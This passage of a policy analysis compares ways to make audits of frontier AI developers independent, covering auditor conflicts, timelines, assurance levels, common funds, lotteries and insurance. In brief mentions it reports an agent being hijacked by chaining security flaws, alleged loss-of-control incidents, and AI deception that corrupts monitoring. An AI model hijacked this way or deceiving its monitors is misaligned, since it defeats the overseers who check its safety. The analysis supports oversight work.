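Regulators that rely on outside experts may all rely on the same ones. METR assists the EU's AI Office under contract, receives funding from the British institute and belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. The ChinaTalk hosts spoke of METR's "monopoly on trust". If METR is wrong about how to test for a danger, several governments could make the same mistake. A regulator that relies on METR's methods would also find it awkward to tell METR that its audit was poor.

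### Ways to widen the pool

Secondments let a regulator borrow a specialist for a year or two. If the specialist's employer keeps paying the salary, the regulator gets someone it could not otherwise afford. But a secondee from a developer expects to return there, and could take confidential information back. Something similar happened in Australia, where a PwC partner who was advising the government on new rules against tax avoidance shared its confidential plans with colleagues, who used them to win clients. The regulator can at least keep secondees away from cases involving their employer or its closest rivals. University researchers make safer secondees, although they may know less about how developers currently work.

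A government could make it cheaper for auditors to sell their shares in AI developers. American federal officials who have to sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest in approved funds or government bonds. Congress could extend this to certified AI auditors, at some cost in revenue. The tax deferral would not compensate them for the growth they would miss, so someone who expected a developer's value to triple might prefer to keep the shares and not become an auditor. The developer would also have to let them sell.

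Legislators can exempt a regulator from normal public pay scales, as Congress has done for the Securities and Exchange Commission and the main bank regulators. Higher salaries would help a public body compete with METR for staff, but it still could not match the shares that developers offer employees. High pay also attracts political criticism, as it did at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

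The fourth remedy is to use people with conflicts of interest but limit what they decide. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some expertise could subcontract or form consortia. In a mixed team, people without ties to the developer would lead the audit and write the conclusions, while specialists with declared ties would explain how the systems work. South Korea might have avoided some complaints about auditors new to an industry by pairing them with people who knew it.

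The leaders of a mixed team may still depend on a specialist whose judgement they cannot check. If a former OpenAI engineer tells them that a strange test result is normal, they may believe it. They could ask a second specialist with ties to a different developer, who would have less reason to protect OpenAI. But that would reveal some of OpenAI's secrets to a rival's former employee, and the two specialists might share an interest in keeping standards low for the whole industry. The team could limit what it reveals by showing the second specialist only the result in question. The shared interest is harder to avoid, but the leaders could ask each specialist for a written answer before either saw the other's, and give both answers to the regulator.

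## What does independence cost in speed?

Frontier models change so quickly that a slow audit may describe a model nobody uses any more. Independence delays some stages of an audit more than others. For example, choosing an auditor without the developer's help can take months, but a biological test takes about as long whoever pays for it.

### Where the time goes

An audit has up to five stages. Somebody appoints the auditor, and the developer gives it access. The auditor then does the fieldwork, which means testing the model, reading records and interviewing staff. The auditor and the developer argue about the draft report, and in some systems a regulator decides what to do about the findings.

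Appointing an auditor can be slow even when the developer chooses freely. Altman promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with its four evaluators 65 days later, on 16 November, according to thezvi. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still finalising contracts in October. Anthropic announced METR's arrangement after 33 days, but METR already knew the company from earlier reviews. A public body would have to run a tender or approve the auditor, but it would not have to negotiate the right to publish if the law had already settled it.

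Waiting times for access also vary without any obvious link to independence. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited three months for access to one Anthropic model and about a week for one of OpenAI's.

Fieldwork often has several rounds. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the auditing institute AVERI describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a developer decides on release. An auditor who is new to the developer will need longer for the first round.

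The table compares each model of auditing with today's voluntary arrangements.

| Stage | Government-appointed auditor | Regulator-accountable auditor | Accredited auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Longer if there is a tender, short if the authority has a standing list | Longer if the regulator must approve each auditor | Short, once there are enough accredited auditors |
| Access | Shorter if the auditor has legal powers, unless the developer goes to court | Shorter if the law sets a minimum | About the same, unless the standard sets a minimum |
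| Fieldwork | Longer if the auditor doesn't know the developer | About the same | About the same |
| Dispute over findings | Longer if the developer has a formal right of reply | Longer if the regulator wants to see what changed between drafts | About the same |
| Regulator's decision | Adds weeks or months | Adds time only if the release has to wait for it | None |

Much of this work can happen before the model is ready. Suppose appointment takes nine weeks, access two, fieldwork four, the dispute one and the regulator's decision three. A developer that starts looking for an auditor when it finishes the model will wait 19 weeks. If the auditor has already been appointed and given access, the wait is eight weeks. It falls to five if the auditor can do three weeks of the fieldwork on earlier versions, although the auditor must then check that the final version behaves like the ones it tested.

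### Release pace and testing time

Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 since the start of the year, or nearly one a week. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic on 9 November, Google on 10 November and OpenAI on 17 November.

If each of the 44 models had needed four weeks of fieldwork, four audit teams would have had to work without a break from January to mid-November. Three months of fieldwork per model would have required 12 or 13 teams. The actual workload would be lighter because many releases are variants. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, for instance, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. An auditor could test that model once and then test each set of safeguards separately.

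Evaluators have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days. In 2025 the main complaint was that tests of finished models had become too short. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, and quoted a GPT-4 tester who said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The same month, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

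A developer can also limit how much work an auditor's advice creates. METR (2025) discloses that when OpenAI asked for comments on its safety experiments with the gpt-oss models, recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. A fix that took a month would have been out of scope, however serious the flaw.

Arrangements in 2026 vary more widely. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack started with two days on site, while OpenAI's pilots last between six weeks and four months. ITPro reports that the pilots also include unreleased models. Some of the work can therefore take place well before a release date.

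Extra time can reverse a finding. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. On further analysis, its experts combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. A tester with a few days less might have reported the flaws as harmless. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the discovery and presents it as a success for cooperation.

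### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. At each higher level, the auditor relies less on the developer's word and needs more time and access to gather evidence instead.

| Level | Time | What the auditor needs | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Several versions of one system to query, and a little non-public information about it | Hidden systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
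| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Logs, computing records, safety cases, interviews across the company and some continuous monitoring | Problems in areas it did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Continuous, over several years | The inner workings of every model, and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
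| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware, short-notice visits and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating, and hardware that someone sabotaged before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

For the chatbot's biological safety case, an AAL-1 auditor could report that it got no dangerous help from the model in three weeks of testing. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated the developer's tests and that customers use the version it examined. An AAL-3 auditor could also say whether the developer had trained another, more dangerous model in a large undisclosed run. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume the developer is actively trying to deceive it, such as checking an arms-control-style agreement between the United States and China.

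In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 perhaps in early and late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. By loose estimates, AAL-1 audits of all 44 models would have cost at most about $26 million, which the four companies could easily afford.

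An audit can last a long time without being thorough. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but that level also requires interviews with staff across the company, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to.

Higher assurance levels require both more independence and more time. An AAL-1 auditor mainly has to disclose its conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, cooling-off periods apply and the auditor should have several sources of income. At AAL-3, an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit. A developer that moves up a level will therefore get audits that are both slower and more independent, and may blame independence for delays caused by the extra evidence.

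### What a yearly audit can miss

Illinois will require audits once a year. Suppose an auditor visits a developer every January. In March the developer finishes training a model that it never intends to sell. Its engineers use the model from April to write code and help train a successor, then replace it in late July. When the auditor returns, nobody is using the model, although the successor may have inherited its faults.

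The chance of missing such a model is easy to estimate. If the developer uses the model for *L* weeks and the auditor's visit lasts *V* weeks, a visit at a random time of year overlaps with the model's use with probability

(*L* + *V*) / 52

If a developer uses a model for 16 weeks and auditors make one four-week visit a year at a random time, the chance that the visit overlaps with the model's use is 20/52, or about 38 percent. Two evenly spaced visits a year, roughly the interval in the proposed FRONTIER Act, would raise it to 77 percent. But visits are seldom random, and a developer that knows the date can first retire a model it doesn't want audited.

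An auditor could still examine the model afterwards if the developer kept a copy and the logs. At AAL-1 or AAL-2, though, the auditor might not know to ask for them, because audits at these levels can't reliably detect an undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues also warn about changes to a released product. A developer can make a recent favourable finding misleading by adding a tool or loosening a filter, without changing the model.

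One proposal is to check different things at different intervals. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so an auditor can examine them once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review, and software would continuously monitor the settings and behaviour of live systems. A certificate would name the model version and safeguards it covers, and would lapse if they changed in a way that mattered.

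The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly suggests testing when a model exceeds the previous best results, even during training, or when an outside development lets users get more out of an existing model. Because of such outside developments, an audit could go out of date even if the developer changed nothing.

Triggers only work if somebody decides how large a change or incident has to be to require a review. According to ITPro, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI. If half of those incidents had each triggered a two-week review, one team would have needed about a year and a half to complete them.

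Continuous monitoring also has limits. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling a model's real interactions does not help to anticipate new problems. The chatbot's auditor could notice dangerous instructions only after a customer had received them.

### Queues for medical devices

Delays in certifying medical devices grew in Europe after the EU tightened its rules following the scandal over PIP's breast implants. The new regulation took effect in 2021. MedTech Europe, the industry association, reported in 2022 that certification took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as before. Manufacturers want lighter rules, so the association had a reason to stress the delay, but official figures also showed a backlog. By October 2022, certifiers had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. In 2023, the EU postponed the deadlines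 for many older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028.

Much of the delay came from stricter rules about evidence. Medical devices that had been on sale for years needed new certificates, often with more clinical data, and certifiers complained that many applications arrived incomplete. Manufacturers still chose and paid their certifiers, so the delay cannot have come from removing that choice.

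There were also too few certifiers. Only about 20 had approval under the new regulation when it took effect, compared with more than 50 under the old one. Independence probably did contribute here, because every certifier had to pass the new examination by experts from several countries, which took a long time while applications piled up. Nobody can say exactly how much of the delay each cause explains.

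The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used private reviewers to save time since the 1990s. For most lower-risk medical devices that resemble one already on sale, the FDA aims to spend at most 90 days on an application. The total time is usually longer, averaging roughly four to five months in recent years, because manufacturers need time to answer questions. Under the third-party programme, a manufacturer can instead hire an accredited reviewer, which sends its recommendation to the FDA. The law then gives the FDA 30 days to decide.

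FDA reports from the programme's early years showed that devices in it got decisions somewhat faster than comparable devices outside it. However, the programme generally excludes the riskiest devices, so it is a poor guide to how quickly anyone could judge a biological safety case. Few manufacturers use it, partly because FDA staff often repeated the private reviewer's work before accepting it. In 2017 the agency agreed with the industry to stop doing so routinely.

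An AI regulator would face the same choice between trusting an auditor and checking its work. Back-checking every audit before release could nearly double the fieldwork. The regulator could instead back-check a sample of audits after release, which would delay no one, and the prospect of being checked would still discourage auditors from softening their reports. But the public would already be using the model by the time the regulator found a mistake.

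The European queue suggests that making AI audits compulsory before there are enough auditors could cause delays. California has allowed for this risk by starting its ban on unregistered auditors only in 2029.

### Do embedded evaluators save time?

AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down, according to a Reuters report published by Channel NewsAsia. An evaluator that already works inside a developer saves the time needed to appoint one and arrange access. It can also follow a model through training instead of waiting for a finished product or the next annual visit.

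Apollo Research makes a related case for outside assessments of training runs. It accepts that developers know far more about their own runs than outsiders can learn, but argues that an evaluator can build expertise about scheming by working with several developers. This works only if such assessments become normal practice, because an evaluator learns little from working with one company.

Embedded evaluators still need time for fieldwork, and disputes over redactions take time too. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs doubts that METR's six people can keep up with Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he proposes judging the scheme by whether Anthropic increases the number of embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

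Embedding evaluators also avoids delay because they cannot stop a release, which is less reassuring. If a release had to wait for METR's report and an official's answer to it, the wait might cancel out the time that embedding saves on access.

Evaluators work faster the longer they stay, but they also grow closer to the developer's staff. Regulators rotate inspectors to prevent that closeness, and each replacement has to learn the systems from scratch. If that takes three months, it uses up a quarter of a one-year placement but only a twelfth of a three-year one. Staggering the departures would at least keep some experienced people on the team.

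There is little evidence on how much an auditor's closeness to the audited company matters. Factory auditors found 4 percent fewer violations when someone on the team had visited the factory before, which is a small loss in exchange for working faster. But those auditors visited briefly, whereas an embedded evaluator shares an office with the people whose work it judges. A 4 percent loss would also be more serious if the missed violations included one that could lead to a catastrophe.

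### Is delay a cost or a benefit?

A developer that waits for an audit may fall behind one that doesn't. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no later model has led for as long. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A four-week wait could take up more than half of a typical lead. If customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards, the audit may leave the public less safe. Delay can also keep an older model in use when its replacement is safer.

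The US government has mostly favored speed. CNBC reports that President Trump is unwilling to slow the growth of an industry that is driving the economy.

The opposing argument is that AI companies are already moving faster than anyone can check. Amodei gave a similar reason for asking the industry to slow down. If some dangers take two months to discover, as the GPT-4 tester said, a developer that releases after two weeks leaves its customers or its enemies to find them. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, says in Global Security Mag that a model going rogue is a business risk, so oversight can help a company survive.

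Much of the disagreement depends on whether rivals must follow the same rule. If every leading developer waits four weeks, their ranking need not change and the objection about losing ground mostly disappears, but it still applies if developers in other countries do not wait. Alibaba, for example, released a new flagship model in the same fortnight as the three American companies.

Delaying a release improves safety if the auditor finds faults and the developer corrects them, but not if the developer is only waiting for an auditor to become available. A delay also does little about dangers that arise before release, because the developer's engineers can keep using the model in the meantime, perhaps to build the next one.

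Slowing that work would require limits on training or internal use, and each developer would want proof that its rivals were following those limits. Krywko explains that Amodei's proposal would have embedded evaluators confirm that a slowdown was real. To do this well, they would need something close to AAL-3, because an auditor at a lower level could miss a secret training run.

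## How could the models be combined, and how would each treat the same bad finding?

A legislature could combine parts of the three models. For example, it could make developers pay for their audits without letting them choose the auditor, or let them choose but require the auditor to send its report to the developer and a regulator at the same time. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), an early paper on AI audits, drew on research from other industries to recommend that a regulator or accreditor choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. Later proposals work out the details and add insurance.

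### A common fund

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a voluntary fund that would select and pay assessors and be run by an independent non-profit. Leading AI companies would each contribute about 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate would be between $10 million and $50 million per company. Even the smaller sum would cover a year of continuous auditing at AAL-3.

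*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the payments compulsory. A fund administrator, with no developers or evaluators in its governance, would collect fees in advance, assign evaluators and pay them as they complete agreed steps. It would not see their findings, so it could not base payment on them. It would also hold a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

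Under both proposals, the developer would no longer select or pay the evaluator, so it would lose most of its power to renew or dismiss them. Kalkar and colleagues would also take away much of the developer's control over scope. The evaluator would write a plan listing the evidence it needs, a separate oversight body would judge whether the requests were proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes.

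The money still comes from five or six companies, which can stop paying if their contributions are voluntary. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has this problem. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board over six years, but the board depends on Meta for later top-ups. Companies that pool money with their competitors may also face antitrust objections. Koivula and Tlaie think independent management would help with those objections.

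A compulsory levy makes the funding secure but leaves evaluators with one dominant client. An evaluator that falls out with OpenAI today can still work for Anthropic, but one that fell out with the fund administrator might have no work. Kalkar and colleagues would limit this danger with published rules and an allocation committee whose members serve fixed terms and step aside when they have a conflict of interest. These measures would make favouritism harder, though companies could still lobby whoever appoints the committee.

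### Assignment by lot or rota

Someone also has to decide which auditor goes to which developer. Koivula and Tlaie would move assessors to a different company after a set period. Kalkar and colleagues would invite evaluators to bid, then choose among the qualified bidders by rotation or competition. A developer could object to a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not name a replacement. Neither proposal includes a lottery, which the Gujarat experiment used.

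The method of assigning auditors matters if some are more lenient than others. If four auditors take turns and everyone knows which one is lenient, a developer could schedule its riskiest release for that auditor's turn. In a lottery, the developer would have only a 25 percent chance of drawing the lenient auditor, as long as it could not withdraw and try again. If it could draw up to three times, the chance would rise to 58 percent. Competitive bidding lets the administrator reward good work, but it gives the people who judge the bids discretion that developers may try to influence.

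The main objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. A lottery could assign computer security specialists to judge a biological safety case. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, warns that a shortage of approved inspectors can have the same effect as a ban, and imagines a system with three qualified firms and nine-month waits.

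Kalkar and colleagues propose approving evaluators for particular kinds of work and letting them form consortia under one accountable leader. A lottery could then include only evaluators able to do the job. But if only two qualify for biological testing, each developer will keep getting the same evaluators, and each evaluator will know that it is likely to audit the same developer again.

### Reports to the board and the regulator at once

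If the auditor must deliver its report to the developer's board and a regulator on the same day, the developer can no longer receive the findings before the regulator does. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar for the largest developers, and Swiss bank audits already work roughly this way. Sending the report to the board makes it harder for managers to bury a bad finding, and sending it to the regulator as well makes it harder for directors.

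Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and the body that oversees evaluators, and to a regulator or court if something needed correcting. A business customer would receive only the findings relevant to its own use of the model. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits. The developer would therefore also lose some of its control over publication.

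Besides making staff more guarded, early delivery may show officials a mistaken finding before anyone has corrected it. Kalkar and colleagues would let the company respond to the findings by fixing the fault or explaining why it disagrees. A panel of other evaluators would examine technical disputes, and any left unresolved would stay on the record. Officials could then read the finding and the objection together. The proposal sets no deadlines for these steps, which matters when a release is days away.

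A regulator that reads every report may still tell the public very little. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* criticises the White House for deciding not to publish its framework for voluntary tests of frontier models. Without knowing who the evaluators are or what criteria they use, outsiders cannot rule out favouritism. The commentary accepts that some details must stay secret because attackers could use them, but argues that this does not justify hiding the criteria.

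### Back-checks by a public body

Back-checks make it more likely that somebody discovers a softened report, without moving any of the six powers. The oversight body that Kalkar and colleagues propose would review a random selection of audits, plus those with the highest stakes and those that drew credible complaints. It could order new analysis at the auditor's expense and suspend new assignments after serious or repeated failures. It would not run evaluations itself, so other evaluators, paid from the fund's reserve, would repeat contested work, much as under the overseer that Brundage and colleagues propose.

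Kalkar and colleagues also suggest proficiency tests like those used in forensic laboratories. Where feasible, the testers would hide simulated cases among an evaluator's ordinary work, so the evaluator could not make a special effort for the test.

The second team may share the first team's blind spots. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that many evaluators and developers' employees belong to the same social networks and think alike about AI risks. The two teams could therefore agree and both be wrong. They might also be competitors, and the second could win work by discrediting the first. Kalkar and colleagues propose having research bodies test the methods themselves and recruiting evaluators from more fields. That would take years, but a public body could already repeat simple measurements.

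### Compulsory liability insurance

Under compulsory insurance, a developer would need cover for the harm its models might cause before it could operate. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes this as an alternative to verifiers that developers choose and pay. The insurer would have its own money at stake when it judged a developer's risks. It could choose and pay the auditor, set the audit's scope and read the report first, so several of the six powers would pass to another private company rather than to the state.

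LawAI, a legal research institute, explains why an insurer might use those powers well. Lower risk lets it charge less and win customers, and after it sells a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that monitor how customers drive.

Insurance can also make the insured company less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He thinks insurance could help most with catastrophes, because a developer that cannot pay for all the damage it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

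Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. He would not let a developer insure itself through a company it owns. Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, similarly proposes making frontier developers share liability, which would give them a reason to watch one another. For the same reason, developers in a mutual would want their rivals to be careful. But they would also own the body that hires the auditors, and might all prefer an easy standard.

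Insurers may be unable to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the customers' claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature without developing good ways to verify such claims. Several insurers, including AIG, have asked governments for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

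A specialised insurer with only five or six clients could demand far more access than an ordinary one. It would still have to hire the same scarce evaluators to interpret what it saw, so insurance changes who employs the auditor.

An insurer also has no financial reason to care about losses above its policy limit. Suppose an epidemic would cause $100 billion of damage and the policy pays at most $10 billion. A fault that adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of such an epidemic costs society $100 million a year on average, but costs the insurer only $10 million. The insurer would not spend $20 million on an audit that would find the fault, although the audit would be well worth the money to society.

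Protection from lawsuits weakens the insurer's incentive further. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes shielding developers that opt into private certification from liability when customers misuse their models. If a customer used a certified chatbot to start an epidemic, the developer might owe nothing, so its insurer would have had little reason to examine the biological safety case.

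### One bad finding, five arrangements

Suppose the chatbot's safety case now claims that the safeguards fail in at most 0.5 percent of attempts to obtain dangerous biological help. Ten days before release, the auditor makes 1,000 varied attempts and 30 succeed, a failure rate of 3 percent. At the claimed rate, the auditor would expect about five successes, and the probability of 30 or more would be less than one in a billion. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 39 percent at the claimed rate.

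The developer can still argue about which answers count. Its engineers might point out that 18 of the 30 contain only textbook biology. Even if the auditor excluded all 18, the rate would be 1.2 percent, more than twice the claimed rate. The engineers might then object that a novice would never use the auditor's specialist wording. That is a matter of judgement, and an auditor under pressure could write that the safeguards "largely" meet the target in ordinary use.

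Suppose better safeguards would take four days to build and two to test. A developer that started at once could still release on time if the repair worked. The auditor would need about 600 new attempts with no failures to be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate was below 0.5 percent.

With a voluntary evaluator, the developer learns of the 3 percent immediately, and perhaps nobody else ever does. Under SecureBio's terms with Anthropic, the evaluator needs permission to publish. Under METR's terms, it can publish without permission. The developer could reasonably redact the successful prompts but would find it harder to justify redacting the failure rate. Only the developer is sure to be able to delay the release. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on unspecified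 criteria. But officials could not act on this finding unless someone told them. An evaluator that presses the developer about the finding risks losing access to the next model.

An accredited auditor under California's current laws would be in much the same position during those ten days. The auditor can refuse to give a favourable opinion, but it has no duty to tell the state and cannot stop the release. The developer can dispute the draft and keep the final report private. But if somebody later misused the chatbot, a victim's lawyer might obtain the report and use it to show that the developer had known about the fault. That gives a careful developer a reason to fix it, but a careless one might ask to hear bad findings by telephone to avoid a written record. The auditor risks losing the client if it refuses to change its finding, and risks losing its accreditation if it gives in and the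 authority finds out.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor accountable to the regulator would have to tell officials about the finding, but might do so too late. Suppose the auditor had approved the safeguards in its previous report and now withdraws that approval. If everyone uses the full seven days allowed for each step, officials learn of the finding three days before release, and the auditor's opinion of the developer's reply arrives 11 days after release. A rule requiring notice within one day would give officials nine days before release instead of three.

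An auditor that considers the danger imminent would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, leaving at least a week to suspend the model before release. The developer could contest the suspension, but amuse on X notes that courts would have limited power to review provisional orders. In Illinois, by contrast, officials might not read the report until 20 days after release, because the law allows 30 days for redaction. Under either law, the developer could hire a different auditor next time.

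If the government appoints the auditor, officials learn of the finding first, and the developer cannot redact what they read. But the engineers who could repair the safeguards in four days may have to wait until the officials decide to tell them. The European Commission could urgently restrict the model if the AI Act applies before release, whereas the British and American institutes could only warn. US Representative Josh Gottheimer wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models, according to amuse on X. The auditor has little to fear from the developer but may displease a minister who wants the release to go ahead.

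The last auditor is accredited, drawn by lot and paid from a common fund. If the rest of the arrangement follows Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the developer and the oversight body both receive the full report, so repairs can start while officials read it. The developer can take its argument about the 18 textbook answers to a panel, but it cannot redact the officials' copy or replace the auditor. The auditor risks little by reporting 3 percent, because its next assignment does not depend on this client. Its main risk is that a back-check shows its tests were unsound. An auditor new to the developer might, for example, have tested the chatbot without a filter that customers' messages pass through.

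Nothing in this arrangement automatically delays the release. Kalkar and colleagues treat an evaluator's findings as evidence and leave the consequences to regulators and courts. Unless another law lets an official stop the release, the developer can release the model with a fault that the oversight body knows about. Compulsory insurance might close this gap if the insurer also received the report, because the insurer could refuse to cover the model until it passed a retest. Otherwise the legislature would have to add a power like the one the FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce.

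### Pressure, expertise and speed

Comparisons between these arrangements rest mostly on evidence from other industries, because outside audits of AI are new. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. Most had no external, independent auditor, and over 66 percent were only concepts or proposals. In the table, (E) marks entries based mainly on evidence from AI or another industry, and (R) marks entries based mainly on reasoning. An (E) does not mean anyone has measured the effect on audits of frontier developers.

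| Arrangement | Developer pressure | Expertise | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluator | High, because the developer controls access to the next model (R); no known case of a changed conclusion (E) | High; inside access has produced findings that outsiders could not make (E) | First agreements took 33 to 65 days (E); no wait for a regulator (R) |
| Accredited auditor | High while the developer chooses and pays; certified auditors in Gujarat falsified readings (E) | Depends on whether the standard rewards knowledge of models or of management systems (R) | Quick once enough auditors have accreditation (R); European device certifiers show the risk of queues (E) |
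| Regulator-accountable auditor | Lower if the regulator inspects the auditor's work, as in American financial auditing (E); dismissal remains a threat (R) | Same pool as above (R); staff may be less open, as pilots were with the FAA (E) | Slower if the release must wait for an official's answer (R) |
| Government-appointed auditor | Little commercial pressure from the developer (R); political pressure possible, as with the changed mandates of the British and American institutes (E) | Good if the state pays enough, as in Britain (E) | Slower to appoint if there is a tender; faster access if the law guarantees it (R) |
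| Accredited auditor assigned by lot and paid from a common fund | Low for measurements, as part of the Gujarat package (E); probably low for judgements too (R), but Korean results on assigned auditors conflict (E) | Auditor may not know the developer, a common complaint in South Korea (E) | Quick to appoint if the list and fund already exist, but slower fieldwork at first (R) |
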